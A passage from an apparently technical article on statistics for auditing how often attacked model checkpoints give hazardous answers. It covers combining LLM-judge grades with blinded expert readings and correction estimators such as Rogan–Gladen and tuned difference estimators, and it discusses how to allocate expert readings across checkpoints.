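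In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search had rejected. The defendants proposed instead that the two sides talk if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some kinds of document were missing. That plan depends on someone suspecting a gap, which is hard to do without seeing the rejected documents. A developer who examines unflagged answers only when something seems odd has the same difficulty.

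Elusion can be low even when the judge is poor. In the invented test it is only 1.1%, yet the unflagged answers include a fifth of the hazardous ones. If 1% of all answers were hazardous, a judge that never flagged anything would have an elusion of 1%. The usual sample sizes can also mislead. Reviewers often used 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Two percent of the 9,125 unflagged answers is about 180, more than the judge missed.

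ACEDS warns that reading only a sample of unreviewed documents, called an elusion sample, can overestimate recall (the lawyers' term for sensitivity), and advises sampling the reviewed documents as well. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes a court order in a chicken price-fixing case that required both. The sample combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded from review. An expert read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The same design would suit an audit of hazardous answers, though the number drawn from each group should depend on how mixed that group is.

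### Experts who know that an answer was flagged

Experts who read only flagged answers also can't be blinded, because they know the judge's verdict on every answer they read and may defer to it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call the medical version of this problem diagnostic review bias. If the result of the test being evaluated also forms part of the final diagnosis, the test is partly checked against itself. An expert who reads the judge's explanation before grading risks both problems.

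The effect of seeing the judge's verdict is hard to measure afterward. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether titles recommended by language models matched a catalog, and people labeled a sample on a form that displayed the judge's verdict. The researchers later relabeled 59 items with the verdict hidden and got the same label for 94.9% of them. They did not treat this as evidence that the first labels were unbiased, because the second form also listed partly different catalog entries, and all three disagreements involved the entries that had changed.

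Experts may also grade more strictly when most of what they read is relevant. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same documents in different batches. They called 54% of the documents relevant when the rest of the batch came from random or uncertain picks, and 42% when it came from documents chosen as likely to be relevant. If experts reading only flagged answers became stricter in the same proportion, they would confirm about 311 of the 400 hazardous answers instead of all of them. Deference to the judge would raise the count, and the developer would not know which effect was larger.

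Mixing in answers that the judge did not flag reduces both effects, if the experts do not know the proportions. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that an estimate of recall is valid only if graders work independently of the process under test. To meet this condition, they built blind grading into the review itself in a lawsuit over an insurer's collapse.

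Randomly drawn unflagged answers measure the judge's misses and also act as decoys, but they are weak decoys. If 5,500 of the unflagged answers were plain refusals, about 180 of the 300 drawn would be too, and experts would soon learn that most answers that attempt the question were flagged. A better decoy is an answer that looks hazardous but that other experts have already shown to be wrong, such as one with a planted mistake.

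### What the decoys showed in an audit of AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used decoys to check an audit of AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They ran three products on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. A model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two model reviewers, one of them the model that had done the searching, then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled ties. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

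A physician on the team then read 30 possible errors, 21 that the panel had upheld and nine it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The physician called 20 of the 21 upheld errors genuine, which would support the panel's decisions if the physician had not also called all nine rejected ones genuine. An outside clinician read 16 others, 12 upheld and four rejected, and accepted all 16. The two clinicians therefore accepted all 13 decoys, the errors the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether nearly all the proposed errors were real or whether clinicians asked to check flags simply accept them.

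The choice of decoys caused much of this uncertainty. All 13 were errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected under a strict standard, for example because the note followed a normal convention. Many may have been real mistakes. If some decoys had been known non-errors, accepting them would have shown deference, and rejecting them would have made a clinician's other acceptances more convincing.

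Fox and colleagues call their 31.3% a floor, apart from any errors the panel wrongly upheld. An error that all 12 searches overlooked could not appear in either clinician's sample. The floor also depended on the panel's instructions. When they rechecked a fifth of the notes with a lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of those notes contained a confirmed error. A developer's count of confirmed hazardous answers would similarly depend on its judge's instructions.

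Suppose the invented developer adds 40 decoys with known fatal mistakes. If the experts accept none of them, the developer can be 95% confident that they would accept no more than about 7% of such answers. If they accept eight, they may also be wrongly accepting about a fifth of the 475 false flags, or 95 answers. They would then confirm 495 answers and report a rate of 4.95%, which is almost exactly right, but only because their false confirmations happen to offset the judge's misses. On another checkpoint the two errors might not cancel. Planted mistakes may also be harder to spot than ordinary ones, in which case the decoys would overstate how much the experts defer to the judge.

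### When reading only flagged answers is enough

Reading only flagged answers can prove that some hazardous answers exist. If a developer claims that no attack can recover the hazardous knowledge, one confirmed answer refutes the claim, and several experts can check that answer with little effort. Finding no hazardous answers among the flagged ones does not support the claim, because the judge may have missed some.

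The lower bound from flagged answers can also settle a decision when it already exceeds the limit. A developer that had promised not to release a model with a hazardous-answer rate above 2% could stop once experts had confirmed that at least 4% of answers were hazardous. With a limit of 4.5%, the same count would not be enough to decide, because the true rate could be above or below the limit.

Experts can also use flagged answers to tell which of two judges is more sensitive, if both judges grade the same answers and the experts read everything that either one flags. Suppose the experts confirm 400 of the answers flagged by the first judge and 450 of those flagged by the second. The total number of hazardous answers is unknown but the same for both judges, so the second is 1.125 times as sensitive. This does not work for comparing safeguards, because models with different safeguards give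 different answers, so the total number of hazardous answers can differ.

Doctors often have good reasons to leave negative results unchecked. De Groot and colleagues note that a surgeon cannot take a biopsy when a scan shows nothing to sample, and that it would be unethical to give a risky test to people who are probably healthy. Reading an unflagged answer, by contrast, harms no patient. It takes the invented developer's experts about ten minutes, so they could read a random sample of 300 unflagged answers in 50 hours, about a third of the time they spend on the flagged ones.

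## How are judge grades and expert grades combined into one estimate?

After the audit, the invented developer has 10,000 grades from the judge and 400 from the experts. Replacing the judge's grade with the expert's wherever an expert has read the answer leaves the judge's errors in the other 96% of answers. If the experts read a random 400, the reported rate falls only from 8.75% to 8.6%, while the true rate is 5%.

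Overwriting also makes the result depend on which answers the experts read. If they read only the flagged answers, about half of their readings remove a false flag, and none adds a hazardous answer that the judge missed. The reported rate would happen to pass 5% after about 690 readings and fall to 4% once they had read all the flagged answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this kind of patching and found that statistical tests on the mixed grades were still unreliable.

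The experts' grades are more useful as evidence of the judge's errors, which the developer can use to correct the judge's grades on the 9,600 answers that nobody has read. Methods for doing this measure different things about the judge, and the choice of method can halve or double the value of the same 400 expert grades.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let *h* be the hazardous-answer rate, *f* the share of answers the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge flags a share *Se* of the hazardous answers and a share 1 − *Sp* of the others, so

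*f* = *Se* × *h* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives the correction:

*h* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the invented test, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%. The numerator removes the false flags that the judge would raise even if every answer were harmless. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause.

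The correction is exact when the error rates are known exactly. If specificity is really 95% but the developer believes it is 93%, the corrected estimate falls from 5% to about 2.4%. A believed specificity of 97% raises the estimate to 7.5%, and one of 91% makes it negative. A random audit of 400 answers can't rule out most of these values, because its confidence interval for specificity runs from about 92% to 97%.

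Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less. If the developer assumed a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 5.8%. Near the true values, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, and a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1. Specificity matters more because 95% of the answers are harmless, so a small change in how often the judge flags them greatly changes the total number of flagged answers.

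Published corrections have failed in this way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the judge's specificity for one film catalog, MovieLens, from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When *f* is zero, the formula can't give a rate above zero for any judge that does better than chance, whatever error rates the developer enters. The paper concludes that the judge's 0% alone puts no limit on the true rate. It also warns against using a sensitivity measured in a different unit. Its own figure of about 20% was the share of defect types that the judge caught, while the formula needs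 the share of defective turns.

### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. The squared standard error is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *h*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

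where *N* is the number of answers the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and hazardous answers in the calibration set, the answers that both the judge and the experts have graded. More judge grades shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the experts, so grading a million more answers with the judge would not remove them.

Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each count in the calibration set, which makes the interval more reliable when counts are small. If the judge caught 16 of 20 hazardous answers, they would use 17 of 22. They also shift the center of the interval slightly and cut off any part below 0 or above 1. In simulations with 200 calibration answers and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the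 judge's raw score almost never contained it, except where false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out.

In the invented test, a typical random audit would contain 20 hazardous answers, of which the judge correctly flagged 16, and 380 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flagged 19. The interval for the corrected estimate runs from 1.8% to 8.4%. If the developer used only the experts' grades, which found 20 hazardous answers in 400, a standard interval would run from 3.3% to 7.6%. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the result is less precise than it would be without a judge.

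Lee and colleagues try to recover some precision by choosing how many hazardous and harmless answers go into the calibration set. When the judge is accurate, the interval is shortest at about

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*f* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*) / (1 − *Se*))

The developer first collects a pilot of, say, ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates, then uses the formula to divide the rest. In the invented test the ratio is 10.4 × 0.5, or 5.2, so 400 calibration answers would split into 64 hazardous and 336 harmless. The standard error would be 1.59 points, compared with 2.0 for an equal split and 1.58 for a random draw with 20 hazardous and 380 harmless answers. The formula does no better than a random draw here because it uses the flagged share, 8.75%, instead of the true rate. The exact formula, which uses the true rate, gives a split of 35 and 365 and a standard error of 1.56.

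### Adding the average gap

The developer can skip the error rates and measure only how far the judge's average is from the experts'. The estimate is

judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) over the audited answers

with 1 for a hazardous grade and 0 for any other. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and it is the core of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. In the typical audit, the judge flags 35 of the 400 answers and the experts grade 20 as hazardous. The average gap is −15/400, or −3.75 points, and 8.75% − 3.75% = 5%.

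The combined estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the audit is random. The method needs only the judge's net error, in which misses and false flags can cancel. It does not make the individual grades any more reliable.

The combined estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree. In the invented test they disagree on 5.75% of answers, while only 5% are hazardous, so the differences between their grades vary more than the expert grades themselves. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.22 points, and using the expert grades alone would have lowered it to 1.09.

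This also happened with real data in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), where model judges rated occupational tasks that workers had also rated. When the judges' ratings correlated weakly with the workers' ratings, the untuned estimator's standard deviation was up to 1.8 times that of an estimate from the workers' ratings alone.

### Tuning how much the judge counts

The remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

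experts' average in the audit + λ × (judge's average on the unread answers − judge's average in the audit)

At λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge's grades. The term in brackets measures whether the audit drew unusually many or few flagged answers. Suppose the judge flagged 40 of the 400 audited answers instead of the expected 35, and the experts graded 23 of the 400 as hazardous, or 5.75%. The judge flagged 10% of the audited answers but only 8.7% of the unread ones, so the audit probably contains a higher share of hazardous answers than the full set. Setting λ to 0.43 lowers the estimate to 5.2%, while the untuned version (λ = 1) overcorrects to 4.4%.

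The best weight is close to the hazardous share of flagged answers (46%) minus that of unflagged ones (1%). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this weight and shows that, for yes-or-no grades, no standard method does better in large samples. It also proves that the untuned estimator beats Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance and the calibration set is a random part of the data.

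With yes-or-no grades, their best estimator amounts to a stratified mean computed after the expert readings are done. It takes the hazardous share of the audited answers that the judge flagged and of those it didn't, then weights each share by the total number of answers in that group. This is why 400 random expert readings with a tuned judge give about the same precision as 590 without one. That is nearly as precise as proportional sampling, but well short of Neyman allocation.

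Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They hid 90% of the votes, estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average width of a 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points with tuning, 35 to 44 without it, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to tell much about which model people prefer.

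In a large sample, a tuned estimator is at least as precise as the experts' grades alone, but the gain may be close to zero. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the tuned estimator's standard deviation was between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of human ratings alone. Martinon and colleagues found a larger gain on their set of AI agent conversations, where the corrected 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from expert verdicts alone.

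In a small audit the weight is uncertain, because the developer estimates it from the same few grades. Arawjo's software therefore shrinks the estimated weight when there is little data, and it does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human grades. The recommended minimum is 30 for each system. Even an audit that meets these minimums may find no disagreement between the judge and the human graders, and the correction then treats the judge as perfect. For that case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to the audit, one false flag and one miss, and disclosing them.

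### What has to stay constant

Combining the grades is simplest when the audit is a random sample of the answers being estimated. Often it isn't, for example because a developer wants to reuse an earlier audit or calibrate the judge on a balanced set with plenty of hazardous answers. Lee and colleagues list what each method then assumes is the same in the calibration set and the new data. The last column below applies each method to an invented checkpoint where 40% of answers are hazardous, using a calibration set where 5% are. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, so it flags 35% of the new answers.

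| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | Nothing, but the judge's share must equal the true one | 35% |
| Experts' share in the calibration set | The hazardous-answer rate | 5% |
| Difference estimator | The average gap between expert and judge | 31% |
| Conditional calibration | The hazardous shares of flagged and unflagged answers | 17% |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | 40% |

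Conditional calibration multiplies the number of answers in each pile by the share that experts found hazardous in the calibration set. That share changes with the overall rate of hazardous answers. Of the flagged answers, 46% are hazardous when the overall rate is 5%, and 91% when it is 40%. The tuned estimator has the same weakness and would also give about 17%.

Chen et al. and Lee et al. therefore have good reasons to recommend different methods. A developer whose experts have read a random sample of the answers being graded should use the tuned estimator, because random sampling satisfies all the assumptions and tuning gives the shortest interval. If the calibration set comes from elsewhere and has a different share of hazardous answers, only Rogan–Gladen remains correct, and only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets.

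Correcting for a judge's error rates can fail badly when those rates were measured on different data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to look for wrong labels among 5,090 images from a difficult computer vision test. When the correction used error rates measured on four other sets of images, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%. When it used error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%, and the human labels alone gave 41%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates could vary with answer length, style or the type of prompt, and suggest estimating them separately for, say, short and long answers. A new attack could change the answers' length and style as well as the type of prompt.

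### When the error rates are known only within limits

Rogan–Gladen treats the measured error rates as exact, and the tuned estimator uses no outside knowledge of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the error rates to a plausible range.

Shen and colleagues start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed grades under assumed values of the hazardous-answer rate, the sensitivity and the false-flag rate. They calculate it from six counts. Four come from the audit, one for each combination of expert and judge grade, and the other two are the numbers of answers no expert read that the judge did and did not flag. The method then searches for the three values that make these counts most probable. With no limits on the search, the result is about as precise as the tuned estimator. Shen and colleagues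 also require the sensitivity and the false-flag rate to each stay inside an interval, calculated from the audit, that has a 75% chance of containing it.

For the typical invented audit, those intervals are about 67% to 87% for sensitivity and 4% to 6.5% for false flags. With these intervals, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the judge's 8.75% flag rate into a hazardous-answer rate between 2.8% and 7.5%. The search looks for values in that range that also fit the experts' findings. The limits tighten automatically as the audit grows.

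Limits reduce variance but introduce bias if they are wrong. Shen and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which the developer fixes both error rates at single values. By their formulas, if the invented developer knew the true error rates, 400 readings would give a standard error of 0.36 points instead of 0.90. But if the assumed false-flag rate were one point too high, the estimate would be about 1.1 points too low, and more readings of the same mix would not remove that error. Fixed values would still be more accurate than the tuned estimator as long as the assumed false-flag rate was within about 0.7 points of the true rate. An equal error in the assumed sensitivity would cause about one-nineteenth as much bias. Shen and colleagues conclude that the false-flag rate matters most when failures are rare.

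The gains are modest when the limits on the judge's error rates come from the audit. On a set of chatbot answers that people had graded for safety, the method's mean squared error was around 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, about the same improvement as adding 40 readings to a budget of 400. Fitting the model separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident cut the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. The mathematical analysis does not cover limits estimated from the same data, so the evidence for that version comes from experiments. Limits from an independent study of the judge would be more informative, if the error rates measured there still applied.

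### When does a judge save expert readings?

The October 2026 auditing study by Choi and colleagues compares two uses of the same expert time. The experts can grade a random sample and report the result, or they can measure the judge's error rates so that the developer can correct its grades by Rogan–Gladen. The efficiency ratio is the number of readings the first method needs divided by the number the second needs for the same precision:

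*h*(1 − *h*)(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² / [*h*√(*Se*(1 − *Se*)) + (1 − *h*)√(*Sp*(1 − *Sp*))]²

When the ratio is above 1, using the judge reduces the number of readings needed. In the invented test the ratio is 0.0267 / 0.0516, or about 0.52, so 400 readings used to calibrate the judge are about as informative as 207 used to grade answers directly.

Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio for 56 pairs, with each of eight models judging the answers of the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, six pairs had a ratio above 1. The best was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that includes images, no pair had a ratio above 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers on that test but also 40% of the wrong ones. Both tests are multiple-choice, with a single correct option to check against, so open-ended hazardous questions may well be harder to judge.

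The ratio is calculated as if the judge's grades were free. Choi and colleagues also worked out how expensive a human label must be before the judge saves money. For the six favorable pairs, the break-even price ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label. Ten minutes of a specialist's time would cost more than most of those prices, so for hazardous answers the judge's running cost matters little compared with its error rates.

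Lee and colleagues found a similar threshold. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for calibration to beat human grading when half the answers are positive. When only 5% are positive, the same formula gives a threshold of nearly 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

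These results are consistent with the finding that a tuned judge makes 400 readings match 590 without a judge. Rogan–Gladen uses the experts' grades only to measure the judge, not to estimate the hazardous-answer rate directly. The tuned estimator starts from the experts' average and uses the judge only to adjust it. Based on Chen and colleagues' large-sample formulas, the table shows how many random readings without a judge would match 400 random readings with the invented judge.

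| True hazardous-answer rate | Rogan–Gladen | Untuned difference | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 77 | 444 |
| 5% | 189 | 320 | 589 |
| 50% | 494 | 772 | 894 |

The judge helps least where the safeguard works best. At a rate of 1%, most flags are false and the judge's grades carry little information about the experts'. Arawjo expresses the tuned gain as

effective readings = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

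where *n* is the number of expert grades, *N* is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between judge and expert. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below 0.2. The invented judge's ρ² is 0.33 when 5% of answers are hazardous, but only 0.10 when 1% are. The developer can calculate it from the audit before deciding whether to use the judge's grades at all.

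Expert grades alone are sometimes better than a combined estimate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined how often researchers would draw a wrong statistical conclusion from text labeled by language models. Without safeguards, the risk was 31% to 50%, depending on the model. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, it was about 20%, lower on average than with any method tested for correcting model labels. Labels from a strong model helped only when there were very few human labels. The study concerned hypothesis tests, where overconfidence does more harm than in estimating a single rate.

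### Finding hazardous answers for calibration

The efficiency ratio also leaves out the work of finding the calibration answers. It assumes the developer can pick the ideal mix, which for 400 readings in the invented test is 35 hazardous answers and 365 harmless ones. But an expert has to read an answer before anyone knows whether it is hazardous. At a rate of 5%, finding 35 hazardous answers by random reading takes about 700 readings, and finding the 64 that Lee and colleagues' rule requires would take about 1,300. Even the pilot of ten would take 200 readings, half the budget.

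Taking the hazardous answers only from those the judge flagged would be quicker, but would make the judge's sensitivity appear to be 100%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded the search for these answers, so the true ratio for the invented judge is below 0.52.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a real example of how few useful answers a random audit contains. A language model labeled job postings and missed 55% of the 13% that truly had the feature of interest. A random audit of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the study needed them to cover ten groups. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items in every group, and choosing more of the unflagged items from places where misses are likely. The developer would then have to weight the readings, as in any sample where some items are more likely to be chosen than others.

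The developer can handle some of this uncertainty by having experts read answers in batches and stopping when the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals become too optimistic if the developer checks them after every batch. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes an interval that stays valid however often it is checked. To estimate the share of news headlines that were misinformation with an interval ten percentage points wide, this method needed 616 human labels, while the best competing method needed 742. The true share was 55%, and the reduction in labels would probably be smaller if it were 5%.

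### Comparing systems

A developer choosing between safeguards needs to estimate the difference between two rates, and uncorrected judge grades can produce a difference that does not exist. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics, where trained raters had given each topic about the same scores. The average score from six model judges agreed well with human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 120 essays). But the judges scored one topic too high and another slightly too low, so tests on their scores found a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002).

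After correction with the 120 human grades, the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different essays in the human sample, the corrected test reported a difference in 5% of cases, the expected false-positive rate for a test at the 5% level. Safeguards that change how a model writes could create the same kind of false difference.

False findings remain a risk even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scales, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. With yes-or-no grades, they became rarer as kappa rose, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the tuned correction to nine common tests and to confidence intervals. It requires a random sample of human grades for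 each system compared.

The developer must also keep the audit separate from improving the judge. If someone adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with the experts, then uses the same answers for the correction, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 9,600. The correction will be too small and the interval too narrow. Arawjo advises setting aside different answers for tuning before anyone looks at the grades. In the invented test, those answers would come out of the same 400 readings.

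### Errors in the experts' grades

These estimates approximate the rate the experts would report after reading all 10,000 answers, which can differ from the true rate if the experts make mistakes. Suppose, as before, that 5% of the answers are hazardous, and that an expert recognizes 90% of those and wrongly marks 2% of the others as hazardous. The expert would report a rate of 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 6.4%, and even a perfect combination of judge and expert grades would converge on 6.4%.

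Choi and colleagues show that the developer can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula a second time, to correct for the experts' errors: (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 5%. This requires a set of answers whose correct grades a panel has settled, and uncertainty about the experts' error rates adds to the other uncertainty in the estimate. The second correction is as fragile as the first. If the experts' false-positive rate were 3% and the developer assumed 2%, the corrected rate would be about 6.1% instead of 5%. Taking the majority grade of three independent experts would bring the uncorrected figure to almost exactly 5%, but three experts would have to read each answer.

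## How should expert time be spread over many attacked checkpoints?

The 5% hazardous-answer rate used so far is an average over 10,000 invented answers from 20 attacked checkpoints. This average can understate the danger, because someone who wants to misuse the model will try several attacks and keep whichever works best. It also depends on which attacks the developer chose to run. Adding 20 attacks that produced no hazardous answers would halve the average to 2.5% without reducing the danger from the original 20.

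Averages are still common in published comparisons. Tamirisa and colleagues compare safeguards by their average resistance across attacks, which is a fair way to track progress between methods. People deciding whether to release weights also need the maximum. Suppose one of 20 checkpoints gives hazardous answers 20% of the time and the other 19 do so about 4.2% of the time. The average is 5%, but the safeguard has failed against one attack.

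### Why the highest observed rate is too high

If experts read some answers from every checkpoint and the developer reports the highest rate, that figure will overestimate the true maximum on average. For example, if all 20 checkpoints truly had a rate of 5% and experts graded 50 answers from each without error, the highest observed rate would average about 11%. Some samples contain more hazardous answers than others by chance, and reporting the highest rate selects one of those samples.

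The table shows how the inflation changes when every checkpoint has a true rate of 5%.

| Checkpoints | Answers read from each | Average of the highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 50 | 11.4% |
| 222 | 50 | 15.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.6% |
| 20 | 500 | 6.9% |

A developer who runs 222 attacks would therefore report a worse result than one who runs five, even if the two safeguards were equally good. The fourth row describes the invented developer, whose 400 readings allow only 20 per checkpoint. The inflation is smaller when one checkpoint's true rate is well above the others. In the uneven version of the test, where one checkpoint has a true rate of 20%, the highest observed rate would average about 21% with 20 readings per checkpoint.

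Choosing the worst-looking checkpoint on one set of answers and grading it on a fresh random set avoids selection bias. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the hazardous share in the second set is right on average for that checkpoint. The developer can generate as many fresh answers as needed, so the main constraint is the time it takes to read them. The chosen checkpoint may not be the true worst, so this estimate tends to be somewhat below the real maximum.

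A developer who needs an upper limit on the worst checkpoint's rate of hazardous answers can calculate a 95% upper confidence limit for each of the 20 checkpoints separately and use the highest. This is valid because the worst checkpoint's own limit has a 95% chance of being above its true rate, and the highest limit is at least as high. The result is cautious. If all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 5% and experts read 50 answers from each, the highest count will typically be about six hazardous answers, which gives an upper limit of about 22%. Even if experts read 20 answers from every checkpoint and found nothing hazardous, the worst checkpoint could still have a rate of about 14%.

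### Screening with the judge, then reading the leaders

The judge can compare the checkpoints before any expert starts reading. With its usual error rates, it would flag about 100 of the 500 answers from the 20% checkpoint and about 41 of the 500 from each of the others. Chance moves these counts by only six to nine flags, so the worst checkpoint would almost always come first. The developer could then divide the 400 readings like this:

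| Stage | What the experts read | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 40 random answers from each of the four checkpoints with the most flags | 160 |
| Random share | 5 random answers from each of the other 16 | 80 |
| Final grade | 160 fresh answers from the checkpoint that the experts' own grades put first | 160 |

With equal allocation, at 20 readings per checkpoint, the 20% checkpoint would have the highest count of hazardous answers outright in about 63% of audits, tie for first in another 18%, and trail in the rest. Its measured rate would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. With the two-stage design, it would lead the other three finalists outright about 96% of the time, and the final figure would have a standard error of about three points.

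The judge's grades can also make the final estimate more precise, through the tuned estimator. At a rate of 20%, the invented judge's grades correlate with the experts' at 0.75. If the judge grades 500 fresh answers and the experts read 160 of them, the estimate is about as precise as if the experts had read 260 answers without the judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a sample-size calculation of this kind, based on how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones.

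This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every checkpoint. Suppose the attack behind the 20% checkpoint makes the model write so tersely that the judge catches only 30% of its hazardous answers and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. The judge would then flag about 38 of its 500 answers, fewer than from an ordinary checkpoint, and the 20% checkpoint would not reach the final four.

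The random share is meant for this case, but it gives only weak protection. Five readings from a checkpoint with a 20% hazardous rate would find at least one hazardous answer about two times in three. Five readings each would also find at least one in about three of the ordinary checkpoints, so a single find justifies more readings but does not identify the worst checkpoint. Ten readings each would raise the chance to 89% but take another 80 readings from the final stage. Equal allocation does not depend on the judge's ranking, and it would still put the worst checkpoint first outright 63% of the time. A developer with no evidence about how the judge performs on this kind of answer should therefore stay closer to equal allocation.

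Estimating the average rate also requires weighting the experts' readings, because each answer read from a leading checkpoint represents 12.5 answers and each one from the other 16 checkpoints represents 100.

### Adaptive searches for the worst checkpoint

Statisticians have studied a more flexible version of this problem under the name best-arm identification. Best-arm methods sample several options, drop those that are clearly behind, and use the remaining samples on the close contenders. Here each checkpoint is an option and its hazardous-answer rate is the reward, so the goal is to find the checkpoint with the highest rate.

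The number of readings needed to tell two checkpoints apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their scores, so a one-point gap takes about 25 times as many readings as a five-point gap. The developer rarely needs to distinguish checkpoints that close, since either would do as an estimate of the worst case, and some methods accept any checkpoint within a stated tolerance of the best.

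A model judge's scores can reduce the number of expert readings needed. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* that a score with correlation ρ to the true outcome multiplies the number of true outcomes that must be sampled by 1 − ρ² in the ideal case. When they replayed data on car-loan pricing, this shortened the search by up to 61%. The invented judge would cut the readings by about 30% on a checkpoint at 4.2% and by 56% on one at 20%. But the correlation isn't known in advance and has to be estimated from the same expert readings. Ma and colleagues found that plugging in the estimate makes the remaining uncertainty look too small, which can end the search too early, so their method uses a cautious upper limit on that uncertainty. Their analysis also assumes normally distributed outcomes, whereas these grades are yes or no.

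Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, studied the case in which the judge's bias may differ between options, as it may between checkpoints. They proved that for any method relying on the judge's scores alone, there is a case where it chooses wrongly at least half the time. The same scores could come from a checkpoint that is truly worse or from one that the judge merely scores higher, and more scores from the same judge do not separate the two. In a simulation in the paper, choosing by the judge alone never found the best option. Adaptive audits matched the accuracy of audits at a fixed rate and cost about 10% less. That saving is small, and adaptive audits require reorganizing the experts' work after every batch.

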